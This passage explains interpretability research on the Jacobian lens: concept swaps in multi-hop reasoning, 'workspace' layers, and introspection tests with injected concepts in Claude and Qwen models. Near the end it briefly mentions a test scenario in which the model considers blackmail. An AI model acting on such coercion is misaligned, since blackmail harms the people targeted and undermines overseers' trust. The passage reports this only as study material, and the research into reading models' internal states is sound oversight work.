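V is a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for the concepts. Multiplying h by V†, the pseudoinverse of V, gives c, the two weights that bring the weighted sum of these vectors closest to h. The function s swaps the two weights.

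Suppose that the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (1, 1, 0), and the activation is (4, 1, 5). The closest that these vectors can come to the activation is (4, 1, 0), which takes three units of spider and one of ant, so c = (3, 1). Exchanging the amounts gives (1, 3), a change of (−2, 2). The swap therefore subtracts two units of the spider vector and adds two of the ant vector:

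(4, 1, 5) − 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (1, 1, 0) = (4, 3, 5)

The new activation contains one unit of the spider vector and three of the ant vector. Its third coordinate is still 5, because the swap doesn't change anything perpendicular to those two vectors.

The pseudoinverse corrects for the overlap between the two vectors. Without it, the scores would be the activation's dot products with each vector, which are 4 for spider and 5 for ant. Swapping those scores would increase the spider component.

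Gurnee and colleagues sometimes apply the swap at double strength, making twice the change. In the example, this gives (4, 5, 5), which is five units of ant and minus one of spider. The amount of the original concept is now negative, a state the model may never produce by itself, so a success at double strength is weaker evidence about how the model normally works.

Each swap stays within the plane spanned by two vectors, and this plane is different for every pair of concepts. A successful swap is therefore evidence that intermediates are sparse combinations of vectors, but not that they all lie in one small subspace.

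### Changing the answer through the intermediate

In the running example, exchanging "spider" for "ant" at every token position changed the answer from "8" to "6". The same method works on intermediate steps that aren't facts. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." Just before the model began the second line, the J-lens showed "fight". When the researchers exchanged "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme had also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the planned ending had influenced the words leading up to it.

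A third prompt was a question in Chinese about the opposite of "small". The J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. Replacing these English words with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". So the intermediate step matched English words, even though the question and answer were both in Chinese.

The researchers also swapped a decision between two versions of a prompt. In both, they showed the model a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and asked it to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. They told it that the latest outcome had made it happy in one version and sad in the other. Both versions mentioned both strategies, but only the one that suited the outcome appeared strongly in the J-lens, as "repeat" or "switch". Exchanging this content between the versions reversed the model's choice in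 both directions.

Success on a single example could be luck, so Gurnee and colleagues tested the swap on 50 two-hop factual prompts with known intermediates. For each prompt, they replaced the intermediate with a random one from the same category, such as another animal, and counted a success only if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top prediction. The swap succeeded on 54% of prompts in Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, a difference of only eight prompts.

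A memorised shortcut can't easily explain these successes, because a direct link between web-spinning and eight wouldn't lead the model to answer "6". The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have taken a shortcut on those prompts, or the J-lens vector may have poorly matched the direction the model uses.

The J-lens matches long words poorly, for example, because it has one vector per token. For "photosynthesis", it has only a vector for the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word without containing it, and averaged the model's activations at the point where the word would come next. They then used these averages to calculate the direction that best separates those passages from the rest.

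They then tested both lenses on 112 swaps, with intermediates from one to four tokens long. J-lens swaps succeeded much less often on the longer intermediates, while the template lens worked about equally well at every length. When they used the template lens's vectors to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". The model had evidently used the composer as an intermediate, even though the J-lens has no vector for the name. However, like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early.

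### Two controls

A swap could produce the expected answer without the model performing the second hop. J-lens vectors overlap, so the vector for "spider" might contain a small component of the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" a small component of the vector for "6". Swapping the animals would then swap the answers directly.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediate or the answer over different ranges of layers. If the animal vectors worked only through the numbers hidden in them, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Changing the number directly does little in those earlier layers, presumably because the model hasn't yet retrieved it, so a small amount of "6" inside the ant vector can't explain the effect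 of swapping the intermediate there.

The timing result doesn't rule out that the model might represent "spider" along many directions, with the J-lens vector no more important than the others. To compare the J-lens part of the representation with the rest, the researchers needed a representation of each intermediate that didn't come from the J-lens. They collected prompts that implied the same intermediate through different clues and asked different questions about it. To build a probe for each intermediate, they averaged the activations on its prompts and subtracted the average over all intermediates. They then split each probe into its J-space component, here made of 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 10 to 15% of the probe's variance.

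They then repeated the swaps on 90 two-hop prompts, using one part at a time:

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The two J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the intermediate's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The small component had about twice the effect of the much larger remainder. Changing the remainder in one layer might lead later layers to work out the new concept and add it to the J-space, which would then change the answer. To test whether this explains the remainder's 28%, the researchers held the J-lens coordinates associated with the intermediate at their values from the unedited run. Most of the remainder's effect then disappeared, as the last row shows.

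The first three rows are stronger evidence than the last. Holding the coordinates fixed blocks the route through the J-space, but it also keeps the original intermediate in place. If the prompt implies China and the edit puts France in the remainder, China is still in the J-space, which may be enough to preserve the original answer. The 6% shows that the remainder can rarely override the J-space component, but the remainder may still contribute when the two agree.

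### Several steps in order

Two-hop questions have only one intermediate result. To follow a longer computation, Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. The intermediate results are 21 and 42. None of the three numbers appeared in the J-lens in the first third of the network, and then all three rose in its ranking together. 21 ranked first at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the last few layers.

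The model may not use the numbers in the order they appear in a readout, so the researchers tested the order of use separately, without J-lens vectors. They averaged activations over many prompts in which the first sum had some other value, subtracted the average for prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference to the activation at a single layer. This edit changed the answer to match the new value at around 71% of the model's depth and had no effect much earlier or later. The equivalent edit for 42 worked at around 79%, and the one for 49 worked only in the last few layers. These depths closely match those at which the numbers appear in the readouts.

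Coordinate swaps on the same problem in Sonnet 4.5 show that later steps operate on the intermediates. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the top answer (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 made 133 the top answer (63 × 2 + 7). Both swaps inserted the same number, so it can't simply have pushed the model towards one particular output. The J-lens also showed "doubled", as if the model had merged "times" and "2" into one operation. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also led to 70 (21 × 3 + 7).

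Swapping did not work equally well for every part of the calculation. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, with only its result appearing there. Swapping the final 7 made the corresponding answer more likely, but not the most likely. When the researchers mapped which parts of the activations influenced the output, most of the influence came from outside the J-space, so the named concepts an observer can follow leave out much of the computation between them.

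This order doesn't always hold in other models. Liu and colleagues studied questions with up to four hops in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, using only questions that the models answered correctly. To see which entities each activation contained, they inserted it into a separate prompt and let the model generate text from it. On two-hop questions, the intermediate entity became readable before the answer, as expected. But on four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer was readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate entity was readable at the question's subject only from layer 5.6.

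Liu and colleagues explain this by a looser process, in which early layers recall many facts associated with the question's words, including likely answers, and later layers select among them. An answer that appears so early may be little more than a guess, though their interventions suggest that it influences the final choice, especially in weaker models and on longer chains. The two findings are compatible because the words of a factual question often hint at the answer, whereas the numbers in an arithmetic problem don't suggest the result by association, so the model has to compute it. The orderly sequence in Opus 4.5 comes from a single arithmetic problem, so it doesn't show how models handle long chains of facts.

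### One representation, many functions

If the second hop uses a general representation of the intermediate, the same edit should work for any question about that intermediate. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts that mention France and ask for its capital, language or continent. They swapped the J-lens vector for "France" with the one for "China" in a band of middle layers, making the same edit on every prompt. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. If the model had relied on a separate memorised link for each fact about France, each fact would have required a different edit.

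Zhang and colleagues' small transformer suggests how a shared representation might develop. They took the intermediate's activation from one question and inserted it into another question that reached the same intermediate from a different starting fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. It did so less often as training continued, while the model's accuracy on new two-hop questions rose. The model learned to combine facts as its representation of an entity became independent of the fact that led to it.

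The full test in Claude covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four members and four functions, for a total of 192 swaps. The answer for the new concept became the top prediction in 76 swaps at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Success varied widely by category. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Months and animals together had 34 successes in 96 swaps, with months doing better. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, often with the new one lower in its ranked predictions. This fits the higher success rate at double strength, since a normal swap may move the activation in the right direction but not far enough.

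Success also depended on how strongly the original concept was present in the J-space before the edit. Gurnee and colleagues measured this by how closely the activation aligned with the concept's J-lens vector. Countries scored highest and number words lowest. Exchanging a vector that is barely present changes little, whatever the model is using instead. The evidence that one representation serves many functions is therefore strong for countries and weak for the other categories.

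Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the number words. The model may calculate with small whole numbers outside the J-space. Or it may hold them in a similar general form, but along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number tokens, so the lens would miss them. The arithmetic problem doesn't show which is right. Swaps failed there for 4 and 17, which were in the prompt, but succeeded for 21 and 42, which the model had to compute. So the model does use J-lens vectors for at least some numbers. But attention can also read a number in the prompt directly from its own token, so the model may not need to place that number in the J-space.

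## Where verbalisable representations appear and how small a share they are

In the arithmetic problem, no intermediate results appeared in the J-lens during the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues found the same early gap throughout their experiments, as well as a second change shortly before the output. They call the layers between the gap and the second change the workspace layers, after global workspace theory in neuroscience. The theory holds that information becomes available for reasoning and report when it enters a small shared store that many brain processes can read. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the workspace layers run from about 38% to about 92% of the model's depth. The researchers report results for only 25 evenly spaced layers, so each boundary could be off by about four percentage points.

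### Finding the boundaries

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the boundaries by comparing the J-lens vectors of different layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures whether the concepts relate to one another in the same way in two layers. Comparing the vectors' directions one by one could mislead, because a layer might rotate all its vectors together without changing those relations. For each layer, CKA starts from a table of similarities between pairs of vectors, such as "spider" with "ant" and "spider" with "Paris". Two layers score high if their tables match. The scores divided the network into an early block covering roughly the first third, a long middle block and a small late one.

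CKA shows that these groups of layers differ, but not what they do. For that, the researchers measured three properties of the readouts:

- **Agreement with the next token** is how often one of the lens's top words matches the model's own top prediction.
- **Peakedness** is the excess kurtosis of the scores. It is zero for a bell curve, and about 95 if one word in a hundred scores high and all the others tie.
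- **Persistence** is how often the top word at one position is also the top word a few positions later, compared with the same count after shuffling the positions.

| Property of the readout | First third | Workspace layers | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the next token | near zero | rises slowly | jumps |
| Peakedness | near zero | high | falls |
| Persistence | near chance | highest | falls towards chance |

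In the middle layers, a few words dominate the readouts, persist over several positions, and mostly don't predict the next token. When Sonnet 4.5 followed the instruction "Count to five and introspect deeply", the J-lens showed "halfway" and "done" alongside "thoughts" and "consciousness", though the model wrote only the numbers. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call these the motor layers, by analogy with the brain's commands to the muscles.

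Gurnee and colleagues chose the late boundary partly by judgement, after looking at the data, and they acknowledge that they have no principled definition to separate workspace representations from motor ones. The next token sometimes appears in the middle layers too.

The early boundary is similar in an open model. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, asked Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers, what the largest land animal eats. They counted related words, such as "mammal" and "vegetation", that the J-lens found in the activations but that weren't in the conversation. These words were absent below layer 20 and common from layer 24 to layer 48. Some persisted almost to the output, but on a prompt about sport, the unspoken words disappeared in the last eight layers and only words from the conversation remained. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, places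 the workspace of the same model between layers 24 and 59, again 38% to 92% of its depth.

The division into three blocks is less certain. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports that a CKA analysis of Qwen3.6-27B gave four or five overlapping bands, two or three of them within the workspace. The reviewer accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but isn't convinced of every detail of its structure. Gurnee and colleagues note that the transitions between blocks are more gradual in some models, and that looking at only 25 layers makes them seem sharper than they are.

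### Blending two countries

All of these measurements depend on the J-lens, so the gap in the early layers could be a fault of the lens. The lens relates each layer to the end of the network, and the early layers are the farthest away. They might contain concepts that the model could put into words, but in a form that an averaged Jacobian can't detect.

To look for a change at the same depth without using the lens, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model an ambiguous input. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, they replaced the country's input vector with a blend of two:

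blend = (1 − α) × (vector for country B) + α × (vector for country A)

They varied α from 0 to 1 for sixteen pairs of countries in forty sentences, and recorded the activation h at the country's position in every layer. They then measured how far h lay along the line from the activation for pure B to the activation for pure A:

share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. For example, if h_B is (1, 1), h_A is (5, 1) and the blend produces (2, 3), the share is 4/16, or 0.25. The second coordinate does not affect the share, because its axis is perpendicular to the line between h_B and h_A.

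If a layer preserved the blend, the share would equal α, as it roughly did in the early layers. From about 38% of the model's depth, however, the share stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched between them at a threshold value of α, meaning that the model represented the input as one country or the other.

One measure of the switch's sharpness is the change in α needed to move the share from 10% to 90%. A layer that preserved the blend would need a change of 0.8. In Sonnet 4.5, the required change fell steeply between about 21% and 42% of the model's depth, so the commitment developed over several layers. Wang and Reid found a similarly sharp switch in Qwen3.6-27B, which needed a change of 0.10.

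An average share of 0.5 could come from a share near 0.5 on every trial, or from the model choosing A on half the trials and B on the other half. To distinguish these, Gurnee and colleagues looked at individual trials using the most ambiguous blend for each pair. In early layers, most shares were near 0.5. Halfway through the network, the J-space component, which lies along the two countries' J-lens vectors, was near 0 or 1 on most trials, while the rest of the activation was still often near 0.5. By the middle of the workspace layers, both had split into two groups.

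### Whether the lens causes the early gap

The blended inputs show that the model itself starts to process the country differently at around the depth where J-lens readouts become meaningful, so the boundary is unlikely to come only from the lens. But the result doesn't rule out verbalisable content in earlier layers. The country is also part of the input, so the experiment tests how the model settles on a word it has read. An inferred intermediate such as "spider" might behave differently.

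Sharp commitment also occurs outside the workspace layers. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes blending two prompts' activations after the first layer and measuring the change in the model's output. The output barely changed over most of the path between the prompts, then changed abruptly at a boundary. The boundaries became sharper with training and with model size, and randomly initialised models had none. Such boundaries may therefore be a general result of training a network to choose between discrete words. Wang and Reid found a much more gradual switch, with a width of 0.55, in Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times in succession. Its readouts still contained meaningful unspoken words, so such words can appear without sharp commitment.

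Distance from the output reduces how often the lens matches the model's final prediction. In Qwen3.6-27B, Wang and Reid found that a readout taken 39 layers before its target matched that prediction only 2% of the time, but it still recovered "Italy" from a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot.

Their experiments on Huginn, a model that applies the same four layers sixteen times, test the effect of distance more directly. When they built lenses for only four target layers, the number of readable concepts seemed to grow with depth. When they built enough lenses to give every layer a nearby target, the growth through the middle of the network disappeared. From about a quarter of the way through until shortly before the output, each stretch of four layers contained between 31 and 44 occurrences of the counted concepts, while the first stretch still contained only 5. A lens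 can therefore create a false trend across layers, but Huginn still had a shorter span of early layers with few readable concepts after the correction.

The J-lens can detect some concepts in Claude's early layers, since it showed the names of unblended countries well before the 38% mark. The gap most likely appears because many concepts take several layers to form, and because the distant target makes the lens miss some of what is there. Gurnee and colleagues don't settle on an explanation.

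### Three measures of size

To count the J-lens vectors active at one position, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activation from a growing number of them, using the sparse decomposition described earlier. Because adding any vector improves the fit a little, even a random one, they stopped counting when the next J-lens vector improved it less than one from a control set of random directions. The count was near zero in the first third of the network and levelled off at a median of about 25 in the workspace layers, though it varied considerably between contexts.

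This is a count of vectors rather than ideas, so "spider", "spiders" and "web" could count as three when the model represents one animal. It also differs from the number of words that rank high in a readout. In Qwen3.6-27B, Mazaheri found a correlation of only 0.24 between a known concept's rank and its weight in the sparse decomposition. The weight was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations.

The second measure is the share of an activation's variance that these vectors explain. Gurnee and colleagues used the median number of active vectors at each of five workspace layers and found that the vectors explained less than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. Wang and Reid found 4.3% in Qwen3.6-27B.

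The figure would change with a larger vocabulary or a different way of weighting the variance. Gurnee and colleagues also built an "oracle lens" for Haiku 4.5, in which one trained model proposes short phrases for an activation and another converts the phrases into directions. A combination of these directions explained 31% of the variance on average. They first rescaled the activations to stop a few highly variable directions from dominating the total, so the 31% isn't directly comparable with the 10%. Still, the result suggests that the J-lens captures only part of what the model could put into words.

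The third measure is the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture most of the variation among all the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues found that this fraction was small in the first third of the network. In the workspace layers, the vectors spread out to span most of the stream. The fraction increased again in the last layers, where J_l approaches the identity matrix and the J-lens vectors approach the unembedding vectors.

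The J-space is sparse but not linearly low-dimensional. One activation may use 25 vectors and the next a different 25, and together the vectors span most of the available dimensions. Deleting everything they span would therefore delete most of the activation. A standard search for the few directions along which activations vary most would probably miss the J-space, because its contents account for little of the variance and are spread over many directions.

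### What lies outside the J-space

Some of the remaining variance may come from concepts for which the J-lens has no good vector. To find out what else is there, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognise in the text, but unlike J-lens vectors, they don't have to correspond to words.

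The researchers passed each feature's direction through the J-lens and used kurtosis to measure how peaked the resulting scores were. One feature responded to numerical limits, such as "strictly positive" or "in the range of 0, 1". Its kurtosis was 20.9, and its top words were forms of "limit" in several languages, although the model wasn't about to write any of them. A feature for the loop variable in a certain kind of program had a kurtosis of only 0.3, and its top words had nothing to do with loops. Features for page numbers in citations and for section headings in academic papers also scored low.

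A feature that just makes the model write a particular word also has a peaked readout, so a high score alone doesn't place a feature in the workspace. The researchers therefore excluded features whose top words often included the actual next token. After this exclusion, the share of features in the J-space peaked at about 15%. In the later workspace layers, J-space features activated less often than average, but more strongly when they did.

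Some of the remaining 85% may still represent things the model can verbalise, because a sparse autoencoder can merge or split the model's own representations, and a concept with no single-token name might produce a diffuse readout. But the low-scoring features were largely for grammar and bookkeeping, which the model needs to process text but rarely needs to mention. The 15% counts dictionary entries regardless of how often the model uses them, so it can't be compared with the 10% of variance.

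### How a small share can have a large effect

The swaps on two-hop questions showed that the J-space component of a concept can influence an answer more than the much larger remainder. This is possible because variance measures how much an activation changes between cases, and later layers may respond weakly to most of that change.

For example, suppose a stream has two coordinates. The first varies between −10 and 10, but its effect on the output reverses from one context to the next. The second varies between −1 and 1 and always has the same effect. The averaged Jacobian keeps only the second coordinate, which accounts for about 1% of the variance if their distributions have the same shape.

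To see how strongly Claude's layers respond to J-lens vectors, Gurnee and colleagues fed individual directions of length one into the MLP block of the next layer. They compared the length of the output with the typical length for random directions r:

gain(v) = |MLP(v)| / median of |MLP(r)|

The gain of J-lens vectors was about 1 before the workspace layers, rose to roughly 10 within them, and fell again near the output. Directions written by individual neurons in the previous MLP had a gain of about 1 throughout.

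A gain of this size could outweigh the difference in variance. Suppose an activation has length 1 and its J-space component makes up 10% of its squared length. This component then has length √0.1, or about 0.32, and the rest has length 0.95. With a gain of 10 for the J-space component and 1 for the rest, their separate outputs would have lengths of 3.2 and 0.95. Real MLPs are nonlinear, so they don't process the two parts separately, and a direction's gain can change when other content is present. The calculation shows only that a small component can plausibly dominate the response.

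Part of this amplification follows from how the J-lens works. Ostrow and colleagues showed that it favours directions whose effects grow through the later layers, so a high gain in the next layer is less surprising than it would be for directions chosen another way. Sparse autoencoders provide a check because their training doesn't involve the J-lens. Among their features, those with the most peaked J-lens readouts had the highest gain, and in the early workspace layers their gain exceeded that of the J-lens vectors. These features may be closer to the directions the model uses.

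Individual neurons show a similar preference for peaked features. Gurnee and colleagues sorted features by peakedness, took equal samples from six ranges, and found the sampled feature that best matched each neuron's input weights. By chance, each sample would contain the best match for about 17% of neurons. In the early workspace layers, the sample from the most peaked 1% of features contained the best match for up to 42% of neurons, and the sample from the least peaked half for only 6%. The preference in the neurons' output weights was strongest in later layers, which suggests that many neurons read from the J-space soon after it forms and more of them write to it closer to the output.

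To see how concepts move between positions, the researchers looked for attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, that pass on J-lens vectors strongly and without mixing them up. A head that receives the vector for "spider" should send on something closer to that vector than to any other J-lens vector. They selected the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers on these two criteria. For comparison, they rotated all the J-lens vectors together, which preserves the angles between them but changes their relation to the model's weights. No heads relayed the rotated vectors nearly as well.

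They then set the outputs of the selected heads to zero. In the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words in the J-lens readout remained in the top 25, compared with 86% after removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. The model's top prediction for the next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. The researchers also injected a concept into the activations over the user's message and asked the model whether it noticed one. Here, removing the selected heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, but removing random heads did not lower it.

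The contrast with ordinary prediction shows that the selected heads have a fairly specific function. But the injected concept was a J-lens vector, the kind of signal the researchers had selected the heads for, so the result is strong evidence that these heads can relay J-space content but weaker evidence that ordinary reasoning depends on them.

Mazaheri studied how a concept moves through the network when the model has inferred it. Qwen3.6-27B read a passage, identified its language, and used a table in the prompt to convert the language into a symbol. Mazaheri took the activation at the answer position from a run with a different language, inserted it at one layer, and checked whether that language appeared in the J-lens a few layers later. The effect was concentrated around layer 39, about 61% of the way through the network, where it was at least 17 times as large as in any layer below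 that region. This held for measures that distinguish well between highly ranked words, but not for percentile rank, which gives almost the same score to first and twenty-fifth place.

Transplanting only the attention output at layer 39 had 85% of the effect of transplanting the whole activation, while the MLP output at that layer worked slightly against the new language. This is compatible with the high MLP gain in Claude, because gain measures the size of the response, not whether it contains the same concept. An MLP that receives "spider" may respond strongly by adding "eight". When the question didn't depend on the passage's language, the attention output at layer 39 carried only about one-sixteenth as much of the language representation. So the task partly determines which concepts attention moves to the position where the model answers.

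## Whether models can report what they hold in mind

If the task determines which concepts reach the position where a model answers, then a model asked what it is thinking of should answer from the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues call J-space contents verbalisable, meaning that the model can put them into words on request. This is separate from the claim that the model reasons with those contents, so it needs its own tests.

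### Naming a chosen or an implanted concept

In the simplest test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. At the colon just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens, and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" and "Rugby" J-lens vectors at every position, the model answered "Rugby". They repeated the swap in fourteen categories, such as languages and animals, using replacements that weren't among the model's ten most likely answers. The replacement reliably moved towards the top of the model's predictions.

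At that colon, however, the model is about to say the word, so the result mostly confirms that the lens works as designed. A harder test uses a concept that the model has no immediate reason to mention. Gurnee and colleagues adapted one from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The user tells the model that researchers may have implanted a thought in its activations, and asks whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about. Gurnee and colleagues also began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, so the model only had to name the concept.

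When nothing was implanted, the model was most likely to name "elephant". The J-lens already showed "elephant" in the user's message, at the comma after "If so", which suggested that the model was attending back to the J-space there. The researchers then added the J-lens vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message, and the model named lightning. In a test with 100 concepts, it named the injected one in most trials. "Lightning" didn't appear earlier in the reply, so the vector doesn't make the model say the word regardless of context. But the model also gives a name when nothing has been implanted, so the experiment shows where the name comes from but not whether the model can tell that something is unusual.

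Lindsey's definition of introspection is stricter. A model's report must be accurate and must depend causally on the internal state it describes. That dependence must be internal, so the model can't infer its state from its own earlier output. The report must also come from a representation of the state itself, which rules out directly translating an impulse to say "love" into the word "love". J-lens vectors are dispositions to say words, so a model that names an injected vector may only be making this kind of translation.

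Evidence on the stricter question is mixed. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B named injected concepts 20% of the time, matching the rate Anthropic had reported. However, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports a failed replication in a much larger model of the same family. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models mostly notice an anomaly without detecting its content. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that, under some prompts, responses and hidden states carry information about which concept was injected. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids the problem of word impulses by asking the model where the injection happened. Its results suggest that models process information about their internal state before answering.

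### A small component that controls the answer

Both of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments insert J-lens vectors, so neither can rule out that some other direction for the same concept would work just as well. To test this, the researchers derived concept vectors from ordinary activations. They gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component and a remainder, as in the two-hop experiments, but this time using 16 J-lens vectors. The J-space component typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

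They rescaled the edits to the same size, repeated the swaps from the "think of a sport" experiment, and counted how often the replacement reached the model's top five answers:

| What the researchers swapped | Replacement in the top five |
|---|---|
| The two J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% |

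Rescaling the components to equal size favours the J-space component. It holds 6.5% of the variance, which gives it about a quarter of the full vector's length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), so rescaling makes it nearly four times as large relative to the remainder as it normally is. This advantage doesn't explain the results of the injection experiment, where the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength, while the J-space component worked nearly as often as pure J-lens vectors. Because the 16 vectors differ from concept to concept, this is evidence that reportable content forms sparse combinations of vectors, not that there is a fixed subspace for report.

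One objection is that the result follows from the method. The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so those directions should be expected to control what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the definition predicts some relationship of this kind. The objection also partly explains why the remainder fails, since what is left after removing the vectors that promote "rugby" should promote that word less.

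But the definition concerns the average effect of tiny changes. After a full-sized change, later layers could still have used the other 93% of the concept's variance to produce its name, and they mostly didn't. The definition also doesn't require the J-space component to be small. According to the theory of Ostrow and colleagues, the lens could equally well select directions that explain most of the variance, so the 6 to 7% is an empirical finding. The two-hop results go further beyond the definition, because changes along the same kind of direction altered an answer that was a different word from the concept's name.

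Viswanath, in *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*, repeated the split on the open model Llama-3.3-70B. The model never named a concept injected through the remainder alone. When Viswanath combined one concept's remainder with another's J-space component, the model named only the second concept. The remainder did raise the log-probability of its concept's word by 21 nats, multiplying the probability by about a billion, but the word started out so improbable that the model still didn't say it. Reports gradually became more frequent as the J-space component included more J-lens vectors, so the boundary between reportable and unreportable content depends partly on how many vectors a researcher allows.

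### Control on request

To test whether a model can deliberately keep something in mind while doing something else, as people can, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", "orange" was the top word in the J-lens over a range of layers, and words such as "imagine" and "thoughts" also appeared. When the model was asked to silently work out 3² − 2 instead, the J-lens at the same position showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successively later layers. In the last few layers it showed the rest of "crookedly", and the model wrote only the sentence.

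The content of a silent task almost never appeared in the J-lens when the prompt didn't mention the task. When the prompt instructed the model to focus on it, the content appeared in a substantial fraction of trials, and more often in larger models. Much of this effect is priming, since merely naming the concept or arithmetic problem in the prompt made the content appear in most trials, and an explicit instruction to focus added only a little. The arithmetic answer also appeared less reliably when the model was given a second silent task.

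Instructions to avoid a concept give better evidence of control. Telling a model "Don't think about X" left X in the J-space about as often as merely mentioning X. People similarly think of a white bear more often after being told not to. Saying "X is irrelevant to this task" reduced X's presence well below the level for a mere mention in every model, though not to zero. Both phrasings prime X by naming it, but only the second gives the model a reason to leave X out of the task. To obey a ban on X, a model may have to keep track of X, which would keep it active. This explanation is a guess. The paper's reviewer was surprised that control on request works at all and has no good hypothesis about the mechanism.

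In trials with 40 concepts, when the model was told not to think about a concept, words beginning with "fail" appeared in the J-lens on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%. The rates were 17% and 30% in the base model, which hadn't yet been trained to act as an assistant, and zero in both models when they were told to think about the concept. The words may show that the model detected its failure to comply. But the banned concept appeared in nearly every trial, leaving hardly any successes for comparison, so the words may be a response to the instruction itself.

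This control seems to be specific to the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, and ran similar tests with verb tense, part of speech and capital letters. The instruction typically raised the imagined property's J-lens score by several standard deviations, but it moved a probe for the same property, with its J-space component removed, by no more than about one. Text that really had the property moved that probe by three to six standard deviations.

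Conversely, a sentence actually in the past tense moved the probe by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. When the researchers asked the model to predict the next word of a past-tense passage, it chose a suitable word, but "past" never appeared in the J-lens. When they asked it about the time of the events instead, "past" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. A model can therefore use a property of the text without the property's name appearing in the J-space, and a question about the property can make the name appear there.

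### What a list of single words misses

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it shows "prompt injection" (an attack hidden in text that a model reads) as two unconnected words. In a test scenario in which the model considers blackmail, it showed only the fragment "black". Its output depends on the model's vocabulary. The reviewer's team studied Qwen 3.6 27B, which has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. On ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse without context, the J-lens showed tokens that mean "what does it mean". An English-centred model might represent the same puzzlement but have no token for it.

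A list of words also omits the relations between them. If a readout contains "spider", "ant", "six" and "eight", it doesn't show which number goes with which animal. The model may well represent such pairings, but the J-lens treats each word separately.

At some positions the top words make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these words are noise, concepts with no single-token name, or real content that they failed to recognise, and they haven't measured how common they are. The method produces at least some of these words. *R-Lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) changes the backward pass of the J-lens to reduce the spread of errors. The modified lens shows fewer irrelevant words in early layers and finds some concepts that the J-lens misses.

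### Lenses for longer concepts

The template lens, which Gurnee and colleagues used to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, doesn't need single-token names. It calculates the vector for a word w from the average activation at the end of passages that lead up to w:

template vector = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average for w, μ is the average over all the words, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much activations vary in each direction. The small constant λ keeps the inverse stable. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and the average for "blackmail" differs from the overall average by (5, 1). With λ near zero, the template vector is (0.05, 1). The first coordinate differs more but gets less weight, because it varies so much that a difference of 5 is a poor sign of "blackmail".

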